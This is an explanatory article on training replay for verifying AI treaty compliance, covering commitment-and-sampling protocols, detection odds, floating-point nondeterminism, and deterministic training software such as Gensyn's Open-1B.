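# Making training replay usable for treaty verification: the open technical problems and their order of urgency

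## How re-executing a training run would check a declaration

Training replay is a way to check a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. An inspector reruns parts of the training on separate computers and compares the results with the developer's records. Researchers have proposed it for international agreements on AI, in which rival states would have to check each other's claims. No agreement uses it yet, and several of the parts it needs are unfinished.

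Current AI models consist of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps. In each step, computers run a batch of data through the model, calculate how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and make the change. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. States might agree to cap the computation used in such a run, or to keep certain material out of the training data. Compliance is hard to see from outside. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and at most the code and the data differ. An inspector therefore has to start with the developer's declaration and then check whether it is true.

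The prover is the party that ran the training, and the verifier is the party that checks its claims. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced replay in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Shavit applied it to treaties, where the verifier would be a rival state or an international inspectorate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, has published a *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements. Besides replay, it covers judging what chips are doing from their power draw and network traffic.

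Re-executing a sample of a training run is a middle course between trusting the prover's logs and repeating the whole run. Logs are easy to fake. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) fabricated the later part of some small training runs by copying statistics from the genuine part and adding a little noise, then gave the statistics to three automatic detectors. Shown one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors rated the fake as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Repeating whole runs would be too expensive to do routinely. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government doing so would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined.

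### The protocol in order

The prover first declares the run's training code, the data in the order they will be used, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each step moves the weights. Ideally it does this before training starts, because a prover who already has the finished model can search for a false declaration that happens to fit it. The protocol in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), designed for customers who pay another company to adapt a model for them, has both sides fix the specification in advance.

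During training, the prover saves checkpoints at regular intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the training state, which includes the weights and everything else needed to continue the run exactly from that step. The steps between two adjacent checkpoints form a segment, the usual unit of replay.

The prover keeps these files and gives the verifier commitments to them, which are short strings computed from the files with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its string, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and detect a change of even one bit. Xia and colleagues mix a random number into each hash so that the verifier cannot test guesses about a file's contents. They also chain the hashes, so the last one commits the prover to the whole history.

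The verifier draws segments at random only after the commitments are fixed. A prover who knew the draw in advance would compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. For the same reason, neither side should control the random numbers. Xia and colleagues propose combining the prover's final commitment with random numbers from a public service that publishes fresh ones on a schedule.

The timing of the draws can also cause less obvious problems. To spare the prover from storing every checkpoint until the end of training, Nguyen and colleagues considered drawing some segments to check after each pass through the data and letting the prover delete the checkpoints for the rest. This cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed in advance, a prover who has seen the last one knows that nobody will check later segments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding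 independently whether to check each segment, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones.

For each drawn segment, the prover then releases the starting checkpoint, the data batches and the record of the end state. The verifier hashes these files to check that they are the ones the prover committed to. It then loads the starting state, runs the declared steps and compares the resulting end state with the recorded one. A mismatch counts against the prover, as does failing to produce a file.

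Xia and colleagues ran this sequence on a model with 7 billion weights, over 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They had planted two falsehoods in the reported figures and a third by including a step in which the weights never changed. Their verifier drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded size of the weight change was zero but the size in the replay was about 0.085. The run shows all the stages working together, though it is tiny by treaty standards and the verifier used the same type of chip as the prover.

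### How much a sample catches

Suppose a run has $N$ segments, of which $k$ are false, and the verifier replays $s$ of them, never drawing the same one twice. The chance of drawing at least one false segment is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick $s$ honest segments divided by the number of ways to pick any $s$ segments. The formula holds if the prover's commitments fixed which segments were false before the draw and the verifier recognises a false segment on replaying it.

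For a run of 1,000 segments it gives:

| False segments | 20 replays | 100 replays | 300 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |

If a tenth of a run's segments are false, replaying 20 segments has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false segment and takes roughly 2% of the original computation. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that replaying 29 segments is enough for 95% confidence. The number of replays needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the run's length, so longer runs need a smaller fraction of their computation replayed. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 segments are false, 20 replays still find at least one about 88% of the time.

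Checking takes much more compute when only 10 of 1,000 segments are false. Twenty replays find at least one false segment about 18% of the time, and raising that to 97% takes about 300 replays, or 30% of the run. Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. Longer runs require even more replays if the number of false segments stays the same. With 10 among 10,000, a 97% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 replays.

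The chance of detection depends on how many segments the falsehood affects. A prover who adds one forbidden document to every segment makes them all false, so a single exact replay exposes the deception. If the same documents all go into one segment, 20 replays will miss them 98 times in 100. Replaying later segments won't reveal them either because, as Xia and colleagues point out, each of those segments may be a correct computation from an altered starting point.

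Sampling suits some rules much better than others. It works against a prover who trained on largely different data or skipped a good part of the declared work, but it is weak against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, because a few data points can be enough to plant one. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that takes little compute will almost certainly miss a handful of altered data points, and they aim to detect larger deviations. Researchers at the company Gensyn instead made every step of a run checkable, so that many volunteers could each replay a few steps and together cover the whole run (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). That requires publishing the data and the checkpoints, which a state guarding its best model would be unlikely to do.

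To help a verifier choose which segments to check, Xia and colleagues tried ranking steps by how unusual their reported figures looked and sampling the highest-ranked steps more heavily. In 200-step runs with five altered steps, a verifier sampling at random would need 74 samples for a 90% chance of hitting at least one altered step. Ranking reduced this to 19 when the alteration was a quadrupled learning rate, but raised it to 92 when the alteration was a skipped update, where the ranking was misleading in two runs out of three. The prover also supplies the figures behind the ranking and can smooth them, so the verifier still needs to do some purely random sampling.

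Checking only a sample of steps does not reduce the number of checkpoints the prover must store. The prover cannot know which steps the verifier will draw, so it must keep all its checkpoints until the draw, and Shavit expects a single checkpoint to take up terabytes. The verifier must also start each replay from the checkpoint before the chosen step, so it may have to replay steps it did not choose. In the 7-billion-weight test, the verifier checked eight steps but had to replay 34, and it took about 145 seconds to check a run that had taken 363 seconds.

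How likely detection needs to be is partly a political question. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes a prover that will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Such a prover won't cheat if the probability of exposure, multiplied by the harm exposure would do to it, exceeds the expected gain. On that reasoning, even an 18% chance of exposure might deter a state with a lot to lose, and a prover that took the same risk in five runs would face about a 64% chance of being caught at least once. But the paper also warns that a mismatch can come from a hardware fault or a software bug. A prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from a detected mismatch.

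### Why two honest runs can differ

All of this assumes that an honest segment, replayed, gives back the recorded result. Often it does not, because computers round. The common 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits, a little over seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 the numbers it can hold lie 8 apart. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders then gives two different answers:

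- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

If the chip adds the two large numbers first, they cancel exactly and the final result is 1. If it adds the 1 to −100,000,000 first, the exact sum is −99,999,999, which the format cannot represent. The chip rounds this to −100,000,000, and the final result is 0.

Training consists largely of sums with thousands of terms, and a chip splits each sum among many small processors before combining the parts. The order of addition can vary without any mistake, because it depends on the program, on how many chips share the model, and sometimes on which processor finishes first. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same training on four chips instead of two, with everything else identical. Some of the model's predicted words changed before training began, and the training error differed afterwards. When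 they repeated the run on two chips, the results matched to the last bit.

The differences start in the last digits, but each training step builds on the weights from the previous one. The experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) changed only the order of addition and the shape of the chip programs during reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The resulting very small numerical differences could grow into large differences in the model's behavior.

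A verifier who repeated an honest prover's entire run on other machines might therefore get a visibly different model, and could not tell whether rounding or fraud caused the difference. This is a second reason, besides cost, to work in segments. Each replay restarts from a recorded state, so rounding differences have only a few steps to build up. Because some differences remain, the two sides must either make the computation give identical bits or agree on a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match, and accept that a prover may try to hide fraud within it.

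### What a successful replay establishes

If every sampled segment matches, then for those segments the declared code, run on the declared data from the recorded start, produces the recorded end. The sampling formula gives the odds that the sample would have missed a given number of mismatches elsewhere in the run. If the run's segments also form an unbroken chain from a fresh random start to the model the prover submitted, the verifier has good evidence that the declared computation yields the declared model.

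The verifier must also confirm that each segment ends where the next begins. Otherwise, Nguyen and colleagues point out, a prover could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. Comparing hashes confirms this with almost no computation. A prover could still hide the switch inside a single segment that starts in one run and finishes in the other. Random sampling would probably miss that segment, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

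A harder problem is that a computation can yield a model without being the one that originally produced it. Baker and colleagues, following Choi and colleagues, distinguish faithfulness (the declared run gives the claimed result) from uniqueness (nobody could practically have produced such a declaration without doing that run). Replay tests faithfulness, but a prover could declare the finished weights as its "random" starting point, leaving nothing to replay. Choi and colleagues counter this by requiring a starting point and a data order that the verifier can confirm to be random. A random data order is impossible, however, when the model generates its own training data during the run, as in much reinforcement learning.

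Replay also reproduces the results of code written to deceive the verifier. Baker and colleagues describe a prover whose "training" program copies precomputed weights from the data file instead of learning them. Every segment would match, so the verifier has to examine the code as well as run it.

Replay also cannot show that the declared run was the only one. A prover could submit an accurate record of a small run while carrying out a forbidden one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat ruling out undeclared runs as a separate task, which they split into accounting for all the work in known data centres and finding any hidden ones. For known data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. The prover must later match that traffic to its declared work.

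Finally, a truthful declaration can describe a dangerous model. If the prover openly declares poisoned data, the training run will still replay correctly, and Xia and colleagues' protocol does not cover that case. Baker and colleagues stress that even a verified cap on computation may not address the danger that led states to agree on it. Replay helps with these judgements because the verifier can examine the data and test the weights with some confidence that they are the real ones.

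For rival states to use the protocol, they would need training software that gives the same result every time and a way to replay a run on chips other than the prover's. The prover's records would have to be complete enough to restart the run from any checkpoint. Both sides would have to agree on what counts as a match, and on a facility that the prover trusts with its secrets and the verifier trusts to report honestly. The whole arrangement would also have to withstand tests in which capable people try to cheat it.

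## What research programmes have listed as missing since 2023

Shavit's 2023 paper already contained most of these requirements. It also required the AI chips themselves to keep evidence of what they computed. Later research agendas have kept the idea of re-executing a small sample, but they mostly propose collecting evidence outside the chips, and one of the newest focuses on showing that no training took place.

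### Snapshots on the chip

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a fragment of the weights. Under Shavit's plan, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the fragment to the prover's storage, and save a hash of the copy where an inspector can find it later. If the times were fixed, the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

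Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they found, the prover would have to produce the fragment that was hashed and a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints of the run behind it. The verifier would then replay parts of the transcript to check that it was genuine. Replay alone reveals nothing about undeclared runs, but a chip used for a secret run would carry hashes that matched no declared run.

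Shavit estimated that, for a prover with 100,000 chips, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of roughly $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast, the estimate rises to 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors if each could inspect 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

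All of this fails if the prover can forge a transcript, and Shavit had no reliable way to detect a forgery. The paper formally defines the problem as finding a protocol in which the verifier's check takes at most a time $J$ and forging an acceptable transcript takes at least a time $F$, with $J small and $F$ very large. Proof-of-Learning, the method Shavit built on, only has to stop outsiders who never saw the original run and who can use less computation than it took, and later papers still found forgeries that passed. A state hiding a forbidden run knows what it did and might be willing to double the run's computation to conceal it.

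Verifiers have one advantage in that the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will run. They can therefore build up a stock of secret tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret.

Shavit left several other problems open. Data-centre chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and firmware has no simple way to tell that work from training. Until it does, some chips would have to be exempt. A prover can commit in advance to a fixed dataset, but not to data that the model will generate during the run. Replay also needs a "trusted cluster", a set of computers with no outside connection that both sides trust, so that the verifier never sees the prover's raw data. Shavit expected such clusters to be hard to maintain and asked for checks that avoid retraining. For example, the verifier might demand extra checkpoints between two recorded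 ones, which an honest prover could recompute but a forger might be unable to fake convincingly.

Some of the work could start without a treaty. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts, build neutral clusters and practise chip inspections with governments and nonprofits.

Choi and colleagues took up the forgery problem the same year, for training data. By their definition, a valid protocol accepts an honest account with probability at least $1-\delta_1$. It rejects any forgery that names different data, and that a prover could feasibly compute, with probability at least $1-\delta_2$. Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be far below one half. They had no protocol that provably meets this standard and offered a set of practical tests instead. One of these uses the fact that a model does better on examples it has just trained on. For an example $d$ and a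 checkpoint with weights $W$, they calculate

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W)$$

Here $L(d, W)$ is the model's error on the example, and $\bar{L}(W)$ is its average error on data kept out of training. They tested this on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, all small by current standards. On average, $M$ was highest at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained the example, then faded. A verifier can therefore take a few examples from each segment and check whether $M$ rises for them at the next checkpoint, without retraining. Such tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, though strong guarantees sometimes still require replay.

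Choi and colleagues assumed a verifier that may see the data and weights and will keep them secret, and they left a confidential version to future work. A domestic regulator might fit that description, but a prover would hardly accept a rival state in that role. They also expected some hardware noise to remain after the prover had fixed the data order and random seeds, so their replay test looks for an approximate match. In both 2023 papers, the verifier has to allow for imperfect repeatability, and neither paper makes removing it a research goal.

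### The move to existing data centres

On-chip evidence depends on chips that have the right security features and the prover cannot tamper with undetected. Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without such features. Two years later Baker and colleagues were more pessimistic, based partly on 18 expert interviews. One hardware security specialist told them that whenever researchers had got hold of a dedicated security module, they had broken its guarantees. Replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips with more secure ones, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

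Baker and colleagues therefore gave much of their attention to devices that inspectors could attach to existing equipment. Network taps would copy the traffic between servers, and other sensors would measure quantities such as power draw. These devices also have a security advantage, because their designers can keep them simple and both sides can examine them. However, a tap that captures all traffic between individual chips would require changes to proprietary hardware right beside those chips.

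In their framework, replay between adjacent checkpoints is one way to check that a prover has declared its training accurately, and the sensors cover what replay cannot. The verifier estimates the total amount of computing from the sensor readings, then uses replay to confirm how much of it the declared runs account for. Other methods could serve the same purpose as replay, including chips that sign certificates of what they ran, so a treaty could do without replay if one of them matured first.

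Their list of unsolved problems shows how far the emphasis had shifted. It includes:

- tests for code and data that a prover has designed to fool partial re-execution;
- models of how long a given piece of work should take and how much power it should draw;
- sensors, network taps and tamper-proof server enclosures;
- software that can tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared work;
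- small clusters that both sides can physically secure;
- research funding, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which skilled attackers try to defeat the system.

Baker and colleagues chose these items because they are hard, important and neglected. Most had received little or no work by early 2025. Several of the security experts they interviewed said the treaty scenario differed from the ones they usually study. In ordinary computer security, defenders can trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company. Under a treaty, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all be working for the same government against the verifier.

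Repeatability is missing from that list. Baker and colleagues discuss it in an appendix, where they conclude that differences between runs that are not due to cheating can either be removed, possibly at significant cost, or modelled statistically. For running a trained model, they found a fairly simple fix for every source of variation they identified. For training, they cited experiments by Choi and colleagues in which hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating. Those experiments are weak evidence for a training run on thousands of chips, and they do not cover a verifier who uses a different type of chip.

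More recent designs put even more emphasis on protecting the prover's secrets. Cankaya separates collecting evidence from evaluating it. Network taps record traffic while the data centre is running, and the verifier later examines a sample of the committed records in an environment with no outside connection. Small, simple devices do the hashing and comparing and control what information may leave, so neither side has to trust the complex re-execution machines to the same degree. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, are the fallback if they become practical.

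The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, took this direction further in July 2026. Its *Plan A* describes how the United States and China could slow AI development and check each other's compliance. The follow-up list of research topics omits training replay and gives two priorities for verification. One is the capacity to retrofit data centres for inference-only verification (checking that monitored chips only run permitted models and do not train new ones). The other is faster progress on privacy-preserving audits and lie detectors.

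*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot recomputation system that the firm is building around network taps. An inference-only scheme would still use re-execution, but the computers would recompute a sample of the answers a data centre sent out instead of segments of a training run. Many of the same difficulties would remain, because an honest answer may also differ in its last digits and somebody still has to run the replay computers. The verifier would no longer need checkpoints of the full training state, but would have to decide whether a program that replays correctly is really doing inference, since training code can be just as repeatable as inference code.

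Amodo also wants "structured transparency", in which the two sides agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check while the weights, data and unrelated infrastructure details stay hidden. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement in Choi and colleagues' paper, where the verifier saw everything.

According to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for such a network tap, Amodo graded the 17 strands of work that the approach needs. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Eleven of the 17 include at least some work that programmers could advance in software alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years from ready. Its author has recommended grants for this kind of work.

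### How often treaty proposals include replay

Broader agendas treat verification of training as one task among many. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list verification as one of six abilities that governance requires; access and security are two others. They apply it to data, computing hardware, models and deployment, and define it to cover any claim about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities or safety. They warn that many of the tools they discuss are speculative, and they do not claim that solutions are feasible.

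Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow a more direct count. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and marked which proposals contained each kind. A selection shows where replay stands:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspections at short notice or on suspicion | 6 |
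| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Verification features on the chip | 4 |
| Verification devices outside the chip | 4 |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 |
| Rerunning declared workloads | 3 |

The three that include replay are Baker and colleagues' report, a 2025 survey of verification mechanisms by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, and a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and others. Scher is the lead author of the last two. The survey lists up to a hundred measures, so its inclusion of replay is weak evidence of replay's priority.

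The count rises from three to five if cryptographic proofs of training also involve replay. Harack and colleagues' 2025 report from Oxford and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* have a mark only for cryptographic proof. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Shavit's paper for both rerunning and cryptographic proof, and Shavit's protocol does rely on rerunning segments. Wasil and colleagues' 2024 survey of verification methods has a mark for neither. It has marks for inspections, chip registration, satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, among others.

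Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on the total computation in a training run, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. Replay could help check such a limit, yet only Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes replay. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests this may be because cutting the power is a crude measure that always works once every large group of chips sits in a monitored building. More precise methods such as replay allow permitted work to continue and make monitoring cheaper. On that view, replay matters much more to states that want to keep training under agreed rules than to those that mainly want training to stop.

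Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. Replay belongs to the first task, which they expect to remain manageable even if dangerous models come to need less computation. They are more worried about hidden chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might stay unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

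Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about monitored chips rests on the assumption that the monitoring works as intended. They do not examine how the United States and China would confirm that about each other, which is the problem replay researchers are trying to solve. They also stop short of recommending that research concentrate on hidden chips, because progress there may be harder to achieve.

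### Common ground and gaps

Four of the agendas set out their own lists in enough detail to compare directly:

| | Shavit | Choi and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names training replay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of evidence | Snapshots by the chip, plus the prover's transcript | The prover's transcript | Chips, taps, sensors and staff | Retrofitted data centres |
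| Differences between honest runs | Allow for them | Fix seeds and data order, allow for the rest | Remove them or model them | – |
| Forged records | Central problem | Central problem | Open problem | – |
| The prover's secrets | Trusted cluster | Left to later work | Trusted cluster or secure chips | Privacy-preserving audits |
| Trials and attacks | Practice inspections, early security fixes | Invites new attacks and defences | Pilots and red teaming | – |

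Protecting the prover's secrets is the only problem on all four lists, and it has become more important. Choi and colleagues could set it aside because they were studying whether the tests worked at all. No state would accept a treaty that left its secrets unprotected, so the later designs start with limits on what the verifier may see.

All the lists that name training replay include forged records as a concern, but the approach to them has changed. In 2023 researchers hoped for a better protocol, ideally one backed by a mathematical proof. Baker and colleagues would still welcome a theoretical foundation, but they also want governments and companies to pay experts to attack whatever methods exist. This is hard to reconcile with Shavit's idea of keeping some tests secret, because outsiders cannot attack a test they do not know about. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and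 withholding others.

The programmes disagree about whether to recommend research on lie detectors. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up their development, provided it happens openly enough that no single government or company can capture the technology. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detectors would make interviews with a developer's staff much more useful, but they don't recommend the research because the technology could be abused.

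Research programmes have paid less attention to institutions than to technical mechanisms. Shavit wanted an international consortium to keep a register of chips. Baker and colleagues compare a third-party inspectorate, which provers might trust more easily, with direct checks between states, which could start sooner and draw on national intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the system and how the parties would settle disputes.

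The most surprising omission is a tolerance for differences between honest runs. Every programme that names training replay acknowledges these differences, but none lists setting a tolerance for large training runs among its main research problems. In Shavit's paper, the tolerance is a symbol, $\epsilon$, whose value depends on how noisy the hardware is. Researchers have since made progress on removing the noise, but the agendas include no agreed way for a verifier to interpret a small mismatch.

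## Training software that gives the same result every time

If an honest replay reproduced the recorded bits exactly, the verifier would have no small mismatches to interpret. An exact replay depends first on the prover's training software. Software is deterministic if the same computation gives the same bits each time on the same hardware. It is bitwise reproducible if the bits also match on different kinds of hardware. By default, training software is usually neither, but engineers have traced the main causes and found fixes for them.

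### Where the variation comes from

An AI chip runs kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel divides its work among many groups of threads that run at the same time. When several groups add to the same number in memory, the quickest method is the atomic add, an instruction that guarantees every contribution is included but doesn't fix the order. Groups add in the order they finish, so the rounding can change from one run to the next.

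Few operations need atomic adds. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains that a language model normally uses none when it is only producing text. Training also has a backward pass, which uses the model's error to calculate a gradient for each weight. The gradient determines how the weight will change. The main problem in the backward pass is attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others. Each group of threads handles one stretch of the text and contributes to gradients in many other places. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) ran nondeterministic attention kernels repeatedly and found that they gave bit-identical results on at most 8% of the input shapes.

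The obvious fix is to make the groups add in a set order, but then they have to wait for each other. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, found that this cut the speed of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel. Much of the waiting comes from a poor schedule. Suppose $n$ processors work through $m$ attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation, and each block of work takes time $c$ to compute and $r$ to add. In a simplified model of attention that only looks back at earlier words, FlashAttention-3 takes about

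$$mn(c+r) + (n-1)r$$

and the best schedule takes

$$\frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2}$$

which is close to half for large $n$. Real chips are messier than the model, and the new schedules made the backward pass at most 1.28 times as fast.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes another solution. Each processor writes to its own area of memory, and a later step adds their contents together in a fixed order.

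Achanta's kernel makes the order irrelevant. Before any group starts adding, the kernel calculates an upper limit on the combined size of the contributions and uses it to choose a scale $\alpha$. It then rounds each scaled contribution $g_c$ to a whole number and adds the whole numbers:

$$\hat{g}_c = \text{round}(\alpha g_c), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c \hat{g}_c$$

This is like rounding every bill to whole cents before adding them up. Whole numbers add exactly as long as the total fits in memory, and the choice of $\alpha$ ensures that it does. For a model with a billion weights, the time per training step was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. So far, the kernel works only on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100.

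Even a deterministic kernel can process the same input differently on different occasions, because software libraries split sums according to the batch size, the number of inputs that the chip is processing together. With many inputs, each processor can do whole sums by itself, but with few, some processors would be idle, so the library divides each sum among several of them. That changes the reduction order, the order in which the chip adds the numbers.

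Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with settings that should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The answers came in 80 different versions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The server had grouped the requests into batches of different sizes. With batch-invariant kernels, which combine numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

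Batch invariance made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, but it slowed a complete server more, with one job taking 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported cutting the average slowdown from about 62% to 34% in an open-source program for running models, and set a target of under 20%. DeepSeek has since written two kernels that make attention batch-invariant. One keeps each text on a single processor. The other spreads a text over several processors when some would otherwise be idle, but adds numbers in the same order as the first. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the remaining overhead as negligible.

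Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a prepared body of text, is less prone to this problem because the batch size is one of the declared settings. A replay that gives each chip the same number of inputs should make the library use the same reduction order. Qiang and colleagues add that large training batches keep all the processors busy without splitting sums, so turning off the splitting slows training only slightly.

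Another option is to leave the kernels alone and record the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested unmodified programs for running models on several types of NVIDIA chip. Repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different individual chips, as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and number of chips sharing each layer stayed the same. The only exceptions came from a kernel for compressed models that used atomic adds. A prover would therefore store one extra whole number, the batch size, each time data passes through the model. These tests did not cover training, where the attention backward pass would still need a deterministic kernel.

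In a large run, each chip processes part of the batch, and the chips add up their gradients before every change to the weights. NVIDIA's communication library sets the order of this sum based on the number of chips and how they are connected. If the cluster never changes, setting the library to always use one method can be enough, and LMSYS did this for a small reproducible run. Gensyn wanted a sum that a single machine could repeat later, so it replaced the library's method within each server. The chips first exchange pieces of the gradients without doing any arithmetic. Each chip then adds up the pieces it has received, in order of chip number. DeepSeek uses a similar exchange followed by a local sum for part of its model, though its stated reason is to avoid the errors that build up when chips add in low precision.

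Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and often to shuffle the data. The same seed does not guarantee the same numbers on every machine, because a GPU draws them on thousands of parallel threads, and the way it divides the work determines which thread gets which number. A counter-based generator avoids this by calculating the number for position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$. LMSYS does something similar when a model chooses its next token at random, so that the same input and seed give the same token regardless of what else the server is processing.

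The order of the training data can also depend on the cluster, because an ordinary data loader divides the files among the chips, and adding chips changes which texts the model trains on at each step. Gensyn instead defines a single stream of text before dividing anything among the chips. One random number generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or computer code. Two others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program then cuts the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens and assigns them to the chips in turn. Window 50 goes to chip 2 on a 48-chip cluster and to chip 18 on a 32-chip cluster, but it belongs to the same training step on both.

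Finally, large runs stop and restart because hardware fails. The restarted run must pick up the data stream at exactly the right place, including any half-filled window left over from the last document. Gensyn's run had seven stretches, each starting from a checkpoint shortly before the previous stretch stopped. The cluster therefore computed some steps twice, and Gensyn compared the hashes from both attempts to confirm that the restarted run followed the same path.

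Restarting on a different number of chips is harder. NVIDIA's training library Megatron Core has a bitwise-deterministic mode, but *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) notes that this mode guarantees identical results only if the division of work among the chips stays fixed. A prover could still change its cluster partway through training, as long as the replay copied the division of work used at each step.

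### Open-1B

Gensyn's Open-1B, released in September 2026, is the most complete demonstration that these fixes can work together. The model has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips, which took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days. The company published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

Donaghy and colleagues aimed for bitwise reproducibility, so that someone with a gaming PC or an Apple laptop could check the cluster's work. Their library of kernels, RepOps, performs every sum in the same order on every type of machine. It also has to resolve differences that arise only between types of chip.

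One such difference is how a machine calculates $a \times b + c$. Some instructions multiply and add together and round once, while others round after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if the machine rounds once, but 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61. Compilers, which translate code into a chip's instructions, choose between the two methods differently on different machines. RepOps always multiplies and adds separately.

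Hardware also differs in how it handles subnormals, numbers so close to zero that the format can hold them only with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's chips and ordinary processors normally keep them. RepOps sets them to zero everywhere, because software can make the other chips do this but can't make Apple's GPUs keep them. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs can also produce different last digits when dividing, which can change even a simple average, so RepOps multiplies by a reciprocal calculated in advance instead.

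To check one training step, a single machine does the work of all 48 chips in turn and adds the gradients in exactly the same order as the cluster did. Within each server, it keeps a running total. Between servers, the cluster added in pairs, so the replay calculates (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) rather than ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4. The replay program saves memory by merging two partial sums as soon as both cover the same number of servers. For a cluster of eight servers, it would hold at most four complete sets of gradients at once instead of eight.

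A step is still a lot of work for one machine. At the speed Gensyn measured on a server with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints. Consumer chips would take longer.

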